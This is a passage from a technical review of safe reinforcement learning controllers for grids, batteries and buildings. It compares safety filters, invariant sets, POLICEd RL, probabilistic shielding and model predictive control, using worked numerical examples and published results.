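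As in Tabas and Zhang's test, the perfect safety record adds little to the proof, since a heavily penalised policy also completed every vehicle episode safely. The tracking errors are more informative because they show how much performance each safe method gives up. With the projection layer removed after training, the drone's policy completed no episode safely, so a policy trained with a filter may depend on it completely and shouldn't run without it.

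The computation was modest. On one graphics processor, the drone's fallback controller took 40 minutes to train and its main policy nearly 13 hours. Each decision took 0.62 milliseconds. When Yun and colleagues added two walls to an environment that already had a ceiling, the number of linear limits rose from 110 to 312, but the time per decision rose only to 0.82 milliseconds. The drone also stayed safe in every episode with the walls.

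Ten state variables are still few for a power grid. In Tabas and Zhang's model each generator has two, so a grid with 54 generators, like the one in the scheduling benchmark described earlier, would have 108. The computation in step 2 grows with the cube of that number, so it would take about 1,260 times as much computation as for the drone. Cubic growth is far better than exponential growth, but step 2 may still be too slow for fast control without the more efficient calculation that Yun and colleagues leave to future work.

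The method also assumes that the plant is deterministic and that its equations, or a simulator that supplies derivatives, are exact. In the battery example, the loads can change by up to 0.02 Hz at every step, so one simulated path can't show whether the fallback controller would handle every possible change. Yun and colleagues list uncertain dynamics and tests on real hardware as future work. For a grid with unpredictable loads, Tabas and Zhang's method gives the stronger guarantee, provided the grid is small enough for an engineer to compute the invariant set.

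## Where does the guarantee come from if the learner has no model of the plant?

The guarantee comes from what the engineer knows about the plant and builds into the controller. The learning algorithm can stay model-free because safety doesn't depend on what it learns. Some methods need the probability of every safety-relevant event, while others need only a bound on how far the plant departs from linear behaviour near its limit. The guarantee fails if that knowledge is wrong. An engineer who knows this much could often use a conventional controller that plans with a model instead. In most published comparisons on buildings, such controllers have done at least as well as learned ones.

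### Why some knowledge is unavoidable

Ceusters and colleagues call their methods model-free and also claim hard guarantees for them. The two claims are compatible because only the learner works without a model. The engineer supplies the constraint functions that check its actions, and those functions contain knowledge of the plant.

Experience alone can't support a hard guarantee. Suppose a battery policy runs for a year and the grid's frequency never falls more than 0.09 Hz below normal. That record could come from a grid where nothing special happens at lower frequencies, or from one where a badly set relay disconnects a generator at 0.095 Hz below normal, which pushes the frequency past its limit. Because the record can't rule out the second grid, a guarantee has to rule it out by assumption. Ceusters and colleagues similarly write that existing methods can offer at most a probabilistic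 guarantee unless the constraint functions are known in advance.

The table ranks five methods roughly by how much the engineer has to know, from most to least. The first is from *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025), and the last is POLICEd RL (Bouvier and colleagues).

| What the engineer supplies | Method | What it guarantees |
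|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all safety-relevant transitions | Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | The chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most $p$ |
| Linear equations and a bound on disturbances | Tabas and Zhang | The plant never leaves the invariant set |
| Functions that test an action | Ceusters and colleagues | The plant never carries out an action that fails the test |
| Recorded steps, to fit a one-step model | Dalal and colleagues | The predicted next reading is within its cap, if one limit at a time needs correcting |
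| A black box to sample, and a bound on its nonlinearity near the limit | Bouvier and colleagues | The plant never crosses one limit, once the trained network passes a check |

The ranking is rough because "known constraint functions" can require very different amounts of knowledge. Checking that a battery stays within its rated power takes one number, but checking that the grid's frequency will stay within its limit requires predicting the next state, which takes about as much knowledge as the linear equations do.

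In the energy site that Ceusters and colleagues simulated, the only limit that needed checking was the heat balance, which required heat production to be within 15% of demand. They didn't have exact formulas for how much heat each unit would deliver, so they fitted approximate ones to historical data. The average error ranged from 0.34% of a unit's output range for the boiler to 1.37% for the heat store. The filter therefore guarantees that the *predicted* mismatch is at most 15%. The true mismatch can be larger, and the average errors don't show by how much.

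Results from Ceusters and colleagues show that errors in the formulas can break the guarantee. They also tested OptLayer, an existing method that moves each action to the nearest one allowed by a set of formulas. With simpler linear formulas for the equipment, OptLayer had a mismatch of 15.6% before training, slightly over the 15% limit. They suggest setting the tolerance below 15% to allow for such errors, but this restores the guarantee only if the engineer knows how large the errors can get.

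### POLICEd RL: a guarantee for a black box

Bouvier and colleagues assume that the engineer can run the plant or a simulator of it but doesn't know its equations. Their method places a *buffer* just inside the limit and trains the policy to push the plant back whenever it enters.

A typical network divides the state space into regions and applies a different linear rule in each. POLICEd RL adjusts the network's layers so that the whole buffer falls within one region. The action is then a single linear function of the state throughout the buffer, so an engineer can check the policy there by looking only at the buffer's corners.

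The plant itself may be nonlinear. Let $y$ be the limited quantity and $\dot y$ its rate of change. The method assumes that some linear formula predicts $\dot y$ to within $\varepsilon$ for every state in the buffer and every action. The engineer needs to know $\varepsilon$ but not the formula. The trained policy passes if, at every corner of the buffer,

$$\dot y\le-2\varepsilon.$$

This is enough to protect the limit:

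1. At each corner the true rate is at most $-2\varepsilon$, so the linear formula gives at most $-\varepsilon$.
2. The action is linear in the state, so the formula's prediction is linear across the buffer too. Its largest value is at a corner, and it is therefore at most $-\varepsilon$ everywhere.
3. The true rate differs from the prediction by at most $\varepsilon$, so it is never above zero. The quantity can't rise inside the buffer, and so it can't reach the limit.

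Suppose a server hall has a limit of 27 °C and a buffer from 26 to 27 °C, with temperature as the only state variable. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 °C a minute, the policy has to cool the hall by at least 0.2 °C a minute at both 26 and 27 °C. Then the hall can't warm up at any temperature in between. If the controller acts in steps, the buffer must also be wide enough that the temperature can't jump across it in one step.

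The proof has several conditions that would be restrictive on a grid or in a cooling plant:

- The plant must be deterministic, so a random change in load isn't covered. Bouvier and colleagues expect that existing techniques could extend the method to uncertain plants.
- It covers one limit, and the other state variables must stay within the ranges used to build the buffer. If the server hall's state included the outdoor temperature, a heatwave beyond that range would void the proof.
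- The action must affect the rate of change of the limited quantity directly. A battery does this for a generator's frequency but not for its rotor angle.
- The number of corners doubles with each state variable. A nine-bus grid with six variables has 64, but a grid with 54 generators and 108 variables has about $3\times10^{32}$.

The bound $\varepsilon$ is the weakest part of the guarantee in practice. Bouvier and colleagues estimate it by sampling states and actions in the buffer and fitting a linear formula to the results. The largest error in a sample can be smaller than the largest error overall, so the engineer has to add a margin. They acknowledge that the guarantee fails if the estimate is too low, and that the condition is hard to meet if the estimate is much too high.

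The corner check also requires the engineer to put the plant into each corner state, right next to its limit. This is easy in a simulator but would be dangerous or impossible on a working grid, so the proof would normally apply to the simulated grid.

In the main experiment, a simulated robot arm with seven joints had to reach a target without crossing a forbidden surface. Each trained policy ran for 500 episodes. TD3 is a widely used learning algorithm, and PPO-Barrier trains a second network to estimate which states are safe.

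| Method | Episodes without a violation | Target reached without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| POLICEd RL | 100% | 93.4% |
| POLICEd RL, trained without a penalty | 41.6% | 41.6% |
| PPO-Barrier | 86.2% | 86.2% |
| CPO | 89.9% | 2.0% |
| TD3 with a penalty | 28.4% | 12.0% |
| TD3 trained without a penalty | 53.4% | 48.8% |

POLICEd RL still needed a penalty during training to teach the policy to push the arm back. Without the penalty, the policy violated the limit in most episodes. The linear buffer makes the policy easy to check, but training isn't guaranteed to produce a policy that passes the check, and an engineer would have to reject one that fails.

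The comparison with ordinary penalties is weak evidence because TD3 violated the limit more often with a penalty than without one, which suggests a training problem that better tuning might fix. The 500 episodes without a violation are also compatible with a violation rate of up to 0.6%, so confidence in a lower rate has to come from the proof and the estimate of $\varepsilon$.

### Probabilistic Shielding: a budget for risk

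When no policy can rule out a violation, Probabilistic Shielding limits the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state to a chosen value $p$, both during and after training. It requires a plant with finitely many states and known transition probabilities, at least for everything that affects safety. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call this a strong assumption but note that most shielding methods make it.

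The engineer first calculates the lowest risk that any policy can achieve from each state. Let $P(s,a,s')$ be the probability that action $a$ takes the plant from state $s$ to $s'$. The lowest risk $\beta(s)$ is 1 if $s$ is unsafe, and otherwise it satisfies

$$\beta(s)=\min_a\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,\beta(s').$$

The usual way to solve this equation is to start from zero risk in all safe states and apply it repeatedly. If the engineer stops early, the result understates the risk, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a variant that produces an upper bound.

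The controller then carries a risk budget $q$, which starts at $p$. Whenever it chooses an action, it also assigns a budget $q(s')$ to each possible next state, subject to two rules:

$$\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,q(s')\le q,\qquad q(s')\ge\beta(s').$$

The average risk budget can't increase, and each state's budget must be at least as large as its unavoidable risk. An unsafe state has a risk of 1, so the budget must cover every chance of reaching one.

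This fixes a problem with the shield of Koenighofer and colleagues described earlier, which allowed an action with a 10% risk at each of four steps, for a total risk of 34%, although a harmless action was available. With a budget of 0.1, the first risky action has to satisfy

$$0.1\times1+0.9\,q'\le0.1,$$

so the remaining budget $q'$ is zero. The controller can take the risky action once and must then choose the harmless one, which keeps the total risk at 10%.

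Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method on small simulated tasks, mostly grids with hazards, with risk budgets from 0.1% to 5%. They report that it stayed within its budget throughout training. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian also learned the constraint but failed to earn good rewards. The largest task was a version of Pac-Man. The safety model left out the coins, which don't affect whether the ghost catches the player, but it still had more than 100,000 states.

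A plant that runs indefinitely needs a different kind of limit. If even the safest action has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a violation at each step, every policy will eventually cause one, so no policy can keep the total probability of a violation within a budget below 100%. The engineer could instead add a clock to the state and set a risk budget for each year. With one-second steps, the unavoidable risk in this example would be about 3% a year.

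### When the plant differs from the model

Tabas and Zhang guarantee that the grid never breaks a limit if it starts in the invariant set, follows the equations, receives the power the controller requests and experiences only disturbances within the bound. The damped battery example, $x_{t+1}=0.9x_t+u_t+d_t$, shows what happens when one of these conditions fails. The deviation $x$ must stay within 0.1 Hz, and the engineer assumes the disturbance $d$ is at most 0.02. At $x=0.1$, the filter allows actions up to −0.01. In the table, the policy takes the highest action allowed and the worst disturbance occurs.

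| Fault at $x=0.1$ | Action carried out | Next deviation | What restores the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.01 | 0.100 | Nothing needed |
| The disturbance reaches 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.110 | A disturbance bound of 0.03 |
| A line trips and changes the factor 0.9 to 1.1 | −0.01 | 0.120 | A disturbance bound of 0.04 |
| The sensor reads 0.08 | +0.008 | 0.118 | Adding 0.018 to the bound |
| The battery is full and can't charge | 0 | 0.110 | Including the battery's charge in the state |

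Underestimating the disturbance invalidates the central step of the proof, that an allowed action keeps the next state in the set. In the damped example, the deviation overshoots by only 0.01 Hz, and the battery has enough spare power to stop it from growing.

The unstable version, $x_{t+1}=1.5x_t+u_t+d_t$, is much less forgiving. With a battery limit of 0.05 and a disturbance bound of 0.02, its invariant set runs from −0.06 to 0.06. Suppose the true maximum disturbance is 0.021, just 5% higher. Even with the battery at full power, the deviation can move from 0.06 to

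$$1.5\times0.06-0.05+0.021=0.061.$$

The plant is now outside the set. If the disturbance stays at 0.021, the deviation reaches 0.109 seven steps later, even with the battery at full power throughout. The correct invariant set would have ended at 0.058. A smaller disturbance would let the battery bring the frequency back, so a violation isn't certain, but the proof no longer rules one out.

Wider disturbance bounds can cover several kinds of error. Tabas and Zhang note that an engineer can treat uncertain coefficients and the error from linearising the grid as extra disturbances at every bus. In the tripped-line example, the change of factor shifts the next deviation by at most $0.2\times0.1=0.02$ Hz, so doubling the disturbance bound covers it. If the bounds are too wide, however, there may be no invariant set.

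A trip on a real grid can change many coefficients at once, and Tabas and Zhang leave changes in grid topology to future work. The Iberian blackout spread within seconds, which would leave little time to compute a new invariant set. An engineer could compute sets in advance for the loss of each line or generator, but the number of combinations grows quickly if several can trip together.

Sensor errors are manageable if they have a known bound, but a sensor that sticks at one value can be wrong by any amount. Koenighofer and colleagues write that ignoring such faults is too optimistic, and that assuming sensors always fail is too pessimistic to be useful. They recommend assigning a probability of failure to sensors and actuators. The guarantee is then probabilistic, even if the shield is perfect in every other way.

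The hardest failures to anticipate come from effects that the model leaves out. The state in Tabas and Zhang's model includes rotor angles and frequencies but not voltages. Their filter would therefore allow a rapid change in battery power that keeps the frequency within its limits but pushes the local voltage past a relay's threshold. Koenighofer and colleagues warn that a shield can't protect against a dangerous state that its model treats as harmless.

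A controller can detect some of these failures by checking whether each new measurement falls within the range the model predicted. In the unstable example, the first reading of 0.061 would show that the disturbance bound was wrong. But the plant may already be beyond recovery by then, and a check that relies on a faulty sensor may miss the failure.

### Why not use model predictive control?

*Model predictive control* uses a model and a forecast of disturbances to plan the best sequence of actions over the next few seconds or hours. It carries out the first action, then plans again from the new state. The planning problem can include the plant's limits as constraints. An engineer who has Tabas and Zhang's equations and disturbance bound could give them to such a planner and skip the neural network.

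One reply is that safety and performance require different knowledge. For safety, the engineer needs to know the worst-case loads. Tabas and Zhang estimate these from the capacity of the equipment, which is easy to look up. To run the batteries cheaply, the controller also needs to know the typical loads, which it can learn from experience. If the training data misrepresent the typical loads, the policy will cost more to run but will still be safe. Koenighofer and colleagues add that a model with only the safety-relevant features can be small enough to analyse even when computing the best policy is infeasible.

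This shows that learning can add something to a rough safety model, but it doesn't show that learning beats planning. A planner can also use cautious bounds for its limits and a separate, more realistic forecast for its costs.

The other reply concerns computing time. Tabas and Zhang's filter uses a fixed formula, while a planner has to solve an optimisation problem at every step. This difference could matter for frequency control with steps of 0.05 seconds, although Tabas and Zhang give no timings for a planner. It matters much less for slow plants. In tests by Ceusters and colleagues, the slowest step of the optimisation-based OptLayer took 6.4 seconds, and the controller had 15 minutes for each decision.

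*Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier comparisons of the two approaches in buildings.

| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Simulated house with a heat pump | Planning outperformed three learning algorithms |
| Home energy use shifted to cheaper times | Learning achieved 62% of planning's cost saving on average |
| Commercial buildings | Both kept the comfort limits, and learning saved less energy |
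| Building simulated for a year | Learning saved 7.1% of energy, planning 7.2% to 8.4% |
| Occupied house | Planning saved 18.1%, learning with a model 20.9%, with overlapping confidence intervals |

Planning did better than learning in all four comparisons that had a clear winner. But Ceusters and colleagues report that in their earlier study of two simulated energy sites, learned policies matched or outperformed a planner that used a linear model. A linear model may describe boilers and heat pumps poorly, so a planner with a better model might have done as well as the learned policies.

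Liebeskind and colleagues argue that these comparisons confuse the effect of the control method with the effect of how strictly the comfort limits were enforced, because each comparison handled the limits in only one way per method. They tested a planner and two learning algorithms on the same simulated house, with 12 penalty weights for breaking the limits. At the largest weight, the three controllers' energy use differed by at most 2%. Switching from penalties to stricter enforcement changed energy use by 7% to 33%. For this house, the choice between planning and learning therefore affected energy use much less than how strictly the engineer enforced the limits.

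With a model, the planner also needed far less operating experience than the learners. Liebeskind and colleagues fitted its five-temperature model to two weeks of operating data. Each learner trained on 1.2 million steps of 15 minutes, or about 34 years of operation, in a fast copy of the simulator. The comparison somewhat favours the planner, which received perfect forecasts, including the heat from occupants and their appliances, while the learners received forecasts of only the weather and the comfort limits.

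Neither approach had a hard guarantee in that study. The stricter learners used Lagrange multipliers, which limit only the average violation. The planner used a very large penalty instead of hard limits, because the house had no cooling and could start a test outside its comfort limits. Liebeskind and colleagues note that even a planner with hard limits can meet them in the real building only to the extent that its model and forecasts are accurate. Model predictive control therefore depends on the engineer's knowledge, as a safety filter does.

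None of these studies compares a filtered learner with a planner that has the same invariant set and disturbance bound. Tabas and Zhang compared their policy with a safe linear controller and a network trained with penalties, but not with a planner. Ceusters and colleagues left the planner out of their safety tests because it can include constraints directly. For a slow plant that a small model describes well, such as a heated house, model predictive control looks like the better first choice. The argument for a filtered learner is stronger on a fast grid with nonlinear equipment, but it has not been tested directly.

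## What do hard constraints cost, and when are they the wrong choice?

Under a hard constraint, a controller gives up any reward it could earn only by breaking the limit. It loses more if the safety filter also blocks safe actions or makes it harder for the policy to learn. In one simulated energy system, though, three learners with safety filters started far ahead of one without, and two of them finished slightly ahead. Hard constraints are the wrong choice for limits that are really preferences. Even when a hard constraint is appropriate, operators need a plan for faults that leave no safe action.

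### Filtered learners can start far ahead

Ceusters and colleagues compared SafeFallback and GiveSafe with OptLayer and an unfiltered learner on their simulated energy site. They scored each method by a loss that combined the energy bill with the mismatch between heat production and demand. A method's *utility* is the unfiltered learner's final loss divided by that method's loss. The unfiltered learner finished with a loss of 5.043 and SafeFallback with 4.899, so SafeFallback's final utility was 5.043 ÷ 4.899, or 102.9%.

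All four learners used TD3 and trained for 15 simulated years. The table gives averages over five runs. The limit on the heat mismatch was 15% of demand.

| Method | Utility before training | Utility after training | Mismatch before | Mismatch after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 35.5% | 100% | 146% | 21.0% |
| OptLayer | 77.8% | 104.0% | 15.6% | 10.4% |
| GiveSafe | 82.8% | 98.2% | 15.0% | 10.0% |
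| SafeFallback | 94.6% | 102.9% | 7.0% | 10.1% |

Before training, each policy chose its actions at random. Without a filter, random settings produced far too much heat, because the units can together supply much more than the site needs. The filters removed most of that surplus. SafeFallback started highest because most random proposals failed its check, and the fallback controller then ran the site. Its 94.6% therefore mostly measures how well that controller's simple, expert-written rule performs, which is to use the combined heat and power unit first and the boiler for the rest. The unfiltered learner took about two years and five months of simulated operation to reach that level.

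A filter can speed up learning because the learner doesn't gather experience with actions it will never use. The site has five controllable units, so if half of each unit's range were useful, only 1 in 32 random combinations would put all five in their useful ranges.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect with a simulated car rewarded for driving fast around a circle inside a walled square. The car learned substantially faster with a filter that kept it off the walls. The gain was smaller in a task where the car often had a clear path to its goal, probably because fewer actions were unsafe.

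The final scores from the energy site are weaker evidence. An unfiltered learner can take every action that a filtered one can, so its best possible score is at least as high. The unfiltered learner in this experiment finished behind two of the filtered ones, so training hadn't found its best policy. Ceusters and colleagues also tuned the learners separately and ended up with different settings, including discount factors. With five runs each, a gap of one or two percentage points doesn't establish which filter is best. The experiment does show that a filtered learner can perform about as well as an unfiltered one that breaks the limit.

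### Overcautious filters give up performance

The reward lost to a hard constraint has several parts. Let $J_{\text{free}}$ be the reward of the best policy without limits, $J_{\text{safe}}$ that of the best policy that never breaks them, $J_{\text{filter}}$ that of the best policy the filter allows, and $J_{\text{learned}}$ that of the policy that training finds. Then

$$J_{\text{free}}-J_{\text{learned}}=\underbrace{J_{\text{free}}-J_{\text{safe}}}_{\text{the limit itself}}+\underbrace{J_{\text{safe}}-J_{\text{filter}}}_{\text{excess caution}}+\underbrace{J_{\text{filter}}-J_{\text{learned}}}_{\text{imperfect learning}}.$$

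Any method that enforces a safety limit loses whatever performance the limit itself rules out. Oh and colleagues prove that a safety filter can avoid losing any more through excess caution. The filter must use the largest possible invariant set and change an action only if that action could take the plant out of the set. The plant must also start inside the set, and its dynamics must not change over time. Under these conditions, an algorithm that would find the best policy for an ordinary problem will find the best safe policy with the filter in place.

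Engineers can rarely compute the largest invariant set. Oh and colleagues write that the standard numerical method doesn't scale beyond six continuous state variables, so they used learned approximations in their experiments. One of their filters had no violations and matched or exceeded the returns of the unfiltered baselines. Those results support the theory for two driving tasks, but they don't show how much a cruder set would reduce performance on a grid.

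Caution about disturbances can shrink the set quickly. In the unstable battery example, $x_{t+1}=1.5x_t+u_t+d_t$, the frequency deviation must stay within 0.1 Hz and the battery can shift it by up to 0.05 Hz a step. If the engineer assumes disturbances of up to $\bar d$, the edge $b$ of the largest invariant set is the point where full power just holds the deviation steady:

$$1.5b-0.05+\bar d=b\quad\Rightarrow\quad b=0.1-2\bar d.$$

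| Assumed largest disturbance | Invariant set | Smallest safe correction at 0.04 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| 0.020 Hz | −0.06 to 0.06 Hz | 0.020 Hz |
| 0.025 Hz | −0.05 to 0.05 Hz | 0.035 Hz |
| 0.030 Hz | −0.04 to 0.04 Hz | 0.050 Hz |
| 0.035 Hz | none | none |

If the true maximum disturbance is 0.02 Hz, an engineer who assumes 0.03 Hz makes the battery use two and a half times as much power as necessary at a deviation of 0.04 Hz. With a maximum above about 0.033 Hz, disturbances alone can push the plant across the whole set in one step, so no invariant set exists. The engineer then needs a bigger battery, a better estimate of the disturbances or a looser limit.

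Restricting the search to linear controllers, as Tabas and Zhang did, or relying on a poor fallback controller can also make the safe set smaller than necessary. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) lists diagnosing such caution as an open practical problem, since it can come from the choice of safe set, approximation errors or the bounds used in the proof.

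A filter can also leave the plant stuck. If the policy keeps pushing outwards at the edge of the safe set, the filter cancels that push, which may leave nothing to move the plant towards its target. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) shows this in a simulation with a disk-shaped safe set. The filter created two resting points on the edge, and some runs settled at one of them. After training with the filter in place, neither point remained and every run reached the target.

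### Projection can hide information from the learner

In the damped battery example, the largest safe action at a deviation of 0.1 Hz is −0.01. Projection changes proposals of 0, 0.02 and 0.05 to −0.01, so all three have the same effect on the plant and earn the same reward. The learner gets no signal that 0 was closer to being safe than 0.05. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* and compare two ways of training with it.

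One design treats the safety filter as part of the system being controlled. The learner proposes an action, the filter projects it to a safe one, and a second network, the critic, estimates the long-run reward of the proposal. All proposals that project to the same safe action have the same true long-run reward. A perfect critic would therefore give the policy no gradient to follow among them, but a real critic's errors may leave enough gradient for the policy to keep improving.

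In the other design, the filter is the last layer of the policy. *Enforcing Policy Feasibility Constraints through Differentiable Projection for Energy Optimization* (2021) uses it for energy control. The critic now sees only safe actions, but the training algorithm has to work out how a change in the network's parameters $\theta$ would alter the filtered action. If the network proposes $\pi_\theta(x)$ and $\Phi$ is the projection, the chain rule gives

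$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\,\Phi(\pi_\theta(x))=\Phi'(\pi_\theta(x))\,\frac{d\pi_\theta(x)}{d\theta}.$$

For the battery, $\Phi(u)=-0.01$ for every proposal above −0.01, so $\Phi'$ is zero and that state contributes nothing to the update, however good the critic is. With several batteries, the policy can still learn to move along the edge of the safe action set but not back towards it. At a corner, where several limits apply at once, the policy can learn to move in even fewer directions.

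Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable reward is the same in both designs, so the choice affects only the policy that training finds. The two designs produce identical updates for one family of algorithms, which choose actions partly at random and use a critic that takes only the state as input. The choice matters for algorithms such as TD3, whose policy gives a single action in each state.

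Tabas and Zhang's gauge map should avoid the problem because it sends each network output to a different safe action. But it requires an explicit description of the safe action set, which projection does not always need.

### A penalty can repair the learning

The usual remedy when the filter is part of the plant is to subtract a penalty for the size of the correction. If the policy proposes $u$ and the filter applies $u^{\text{safe}}$, the penalty is

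$$w\,\lVert u-u^{\text{safe}}\rVert^2.$$

Now a proposal of 0.05 scores worse than a proposal of 0.02, and the learner has a reason to move towards the safe actions.

Markgraf and colleagues test two remedies for the design with the filter inside the policy. A *per-sample loss* adds the same squared distance directly to the function the policy is trained to minimise. It accounts only for the present correction and can move a proposed action to the edge of the safe set but no further. The *penalty critic*, which they introduce, is an extra network trained to estimate all future corrections, so the policy can also learn to choose actions well inside the set.

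They compared the designs on four simulated tasks. In the building task, the controller ran a battery and a heat pump and had to keep the indoor temperature between 18 and 24 °C while limiting the electricity bill. The table gives average returns for TD3, and returns closer to zero are better. For each remedy, it shows the return for the best of four weights.

| Task | Filter in plant | With reward penalty | Filter in policy | With per-sample loss | With penalty critic |
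|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Drone | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, putting the filter inside the policy gave clearly worse results in three of the four tasks, partly because several training runs failed to converge. With the better of its two remedies, it matched or beat the other design within the variation between runs. That variation was large, with a standard deviation of 19 for the worst building result and 5 for the best. Picking the best weight after the test also makes the remedies look better than they are.

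The improvement required much more computation. In the building task, training took about 12 times as long with the filter inside the policy. An engineer could reasonably start by treating the filter as part of the plant, since doing so requires no change to the learning algorithm.

A policy can need fewer corrections and still perform worse. In the building task, the reward penalty reduced the filter's interventions from about 17 per run to 3 at the smallest weight and to none at the two largest, but the average return got worse at every weight. A policy can avoid corrections by staying so far from the limits that it runs the building poorly.

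These weights are as hard to tune as the penalties discussed earlier. With a different algorithm, A2C, a weight of 0.5 improved the pendulum's average return from −177 to −25, but a weight of 2 improved it only to −156. A bad choice does much less harm here, though. It can waste energy or training time, but it can't let an unsafe action through, because the filter enforces the limit and the penalty only helps the policy learn.

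Skipping this adaptation and adding the filter only after training may reduce performance. *FAITH* (2026) trains a policy and a learned filter together, and the task return fell when the policy no longer trained through the filter. Oh and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a policy that did not account for its filter kept proposing unsafe actions, so control switched back and forth between the policy and the filter.

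### When a fault leaves no safe action

In the damped battery example, $x_{t+1}=0.9x_t+u_t+d_t$, suppose that a large generator trips and the deviation falls to −0.16 Hz. Even with the battery at full power, the worst allowed disturbance takes the next deviation to

$$-0.144+0.05-0.02=-0.114.$$

No action is certain to bring the frequency back within 0.1 Hz, so the safe action set is empty and the projection has no solution. A program that responds with an error or repeats its last action could make the fault worse.

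The filter therefore needs a rule for breaking the limit by as little as possible. A common way is to add a *slack variable* $\xi$, the amount by which the filter lets the plant exceed the limit. For the lower limit and a proposal $\mu$, the filter solves

$$\min_{u,\,\xi\ge0}\ \tfrac12(u-\mu)^2+\rho\,\xi\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0.9x+u-0.02\ge-0.1-\xi,\quad |u|\le0.05.$$

This is also a penalty, but its weight is much easier to set than the weight of a penalty in the reward. The penalty is proportional to the excess, so a large enough finite weight makes it exact. The multiplier equals the size of the correction, which is at most 0.1 because the battery's range runs from −0.05 to 0.05. With $\rho$ at 0.1 or above, the filter therefore meets the limit whenever some action can. At −0.16 Hz it uses full power and leaves a slack of 0.014. If no further fault occurs, the frequency is back within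 its limit after the next step.

The filter also has to return the plant reliably to the safe set if it leaves. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that filters which only check whether the plant is in a precomputed set don't guarantee recovery once it is outside. The paper turns such a set into a control barrier function that steers the plant back, provided the set meets a stricter invariance condition. No filter can guarantee recovery from every fault, because some faults leave the plant in a state from which no control action can return it to safety.

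An emergency measure helps by adding actions the controller doesn't normally have. *Load shedding*, which disconnects some customers, is the usual measure when frequency is falling because generation can't meet demand. In the example, disconnecting enough customers to raise the frequency by 0.014 Hz in that step would bring the worst case back to −0.1 Hz. The Iberian blackout showed that the measure has to suit the fault.

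*Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning, model predictive control and decision tree-based home energy management systems* (2024) describes a small version of this arrangement. The energy manager chooses set-points every 15 minutes, and a safety layer checks them against new measurements every five seconds. If the set-points are too far from any feasible action, a fallback takes over and reduces electric car charging so that the home's main breaker doesn't trip.

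### When limits conflict

Two reasonable limits can be impossible to satisfy together. Suppose ten electric cars each need 12 kilowatts to be charged on time, but their transformer can carry only 100 kilowatts. The controller must either overload the transformer or leave some cars undercharged. Grid operators faced a harder conflict before the Iberian blackout, when damping the oscillations raised the voltage.

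The engineer can rank the limits in advance. For the charging station, the filter would then work in stages:

1. It finds the smallest possible overload of the transformer, which is zero.
2. Without increasing that overload, it finds the smallest possible shortfall in charging, which is 20 kilowatts.
3. Among the actions that achieve both, it applies the one closest to the policy's proposal. If the policy proposed 12 kilowatts for each car, each gets 10.

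This rule ranks avoiding an overload above driver satisfaction, so it never allows an overload for the sake of satisfying drivers. A weighted sum could allow one if the engineer chose the weights badly. The drawback of ranking is that the filter would cut charging by any amount to avoid even a trivial overload. If the transformer tolerates a brief overload, the engineer should include that tolerance in the limit.

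Conflicts may be easier to notice before a controller is in use. An engineer who computes an invariant set for limits that always conflict will find that the set is empty. Training can also provide a warning. *Power Setpoint Tracking for Large-Scale EV Charging* (2026) trains a charging policy with a limit on transformer overload and a minimum level of driver satisfaction, and adjusts the penalty for violating each during training. Both constraints approximately held in its test on one network. In another setting, the overload penalty kept rising, so the paper describes the target as apparently unattainable.

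### When the limit is a preference, or is wrong

A hard constraint on a preference can cost more than it's worth because it must cover the worst case. In the earlier server-hall example, three loads each add up to 1 °C an hour, the limit is 30 °C, and a set-point of 27 °C is always safe. The hall averages only 28.5 °C at that setting. If the operator can accept a slight excess in 1% of hours, the set-point can rise by $x$, where

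$$\frac{x^3}{6}=0.01\quad\Rightarrow\quad x\approx0.39.$$

At 1 unit of money per degree, that saves 0.39 units an hour. A cap on the average amount of violation would suit this limit better than a filter that allows none. The same saving wouldn't justify risking a violation if the limit were the frequency at which a grid's emergency measures begin.

Approximate filters can also be enough for preferences. Chzhen and Donti (2026), in *Improving Feasibility via Fast Autoencoder-Based Projections*, train a network that maps proposed actions into a simple shape such as a ball, moves any outliers inside it, and maps them back. On their optimisation problems, the method met the constraints close to 100% of the time and took a fraction of a millisecond. They recommend it where speed matters more than strict compliance, not as a replacement for exact projection where a limit must hold.

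A limit can also have the wrong value. Ceusters and colleagues set their heat tolerance at 15% to keep the computation manageable, and they acknowledge that this is relatively high. During training, SafeFallback's mismatch rose from 7.0% to 10.1% because supplying less heat saves money. The filter worked as intended, since the mismatch stayed within the tolerance, but a residential heating operator might well consider 10% too much.

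A limit that is too strict can be dangerous in an emergency. Suppose an engineer prevents voltage swings by letting the battery's effect on frequency change by at most 0.01 Hz per step. When the generator trips and the frequency deviation reaches −0.16 Hz, an idle battery can add only 0.01 Hz in the next step instead of 0.05 Hz, so the worst-case deviation is −0.154 Hz instead of −0.114 Hz. This ramp limit needs a lower priority than the frequency limit, or an exception for emergencies.

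A penalty based on the wrong limit also trains the wrong behaviour, so these errors aren't a reason to prefer penalties. A filter is often easier to correct. If investigators find that nearby relays trip at a lower voltage than the rules state, the engineer can lower the cap in the filter and recompute the safe set. The new limit applies as soon as the filter is updated, though the policy may perform worse until it adapts. With penalties alone, the old limit is built into the network's parameters, so the engineer has to retrain and retest the controller before the correction takes effect.

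## How are learning controllers kept within limits in operating plants, and what do the rules require?

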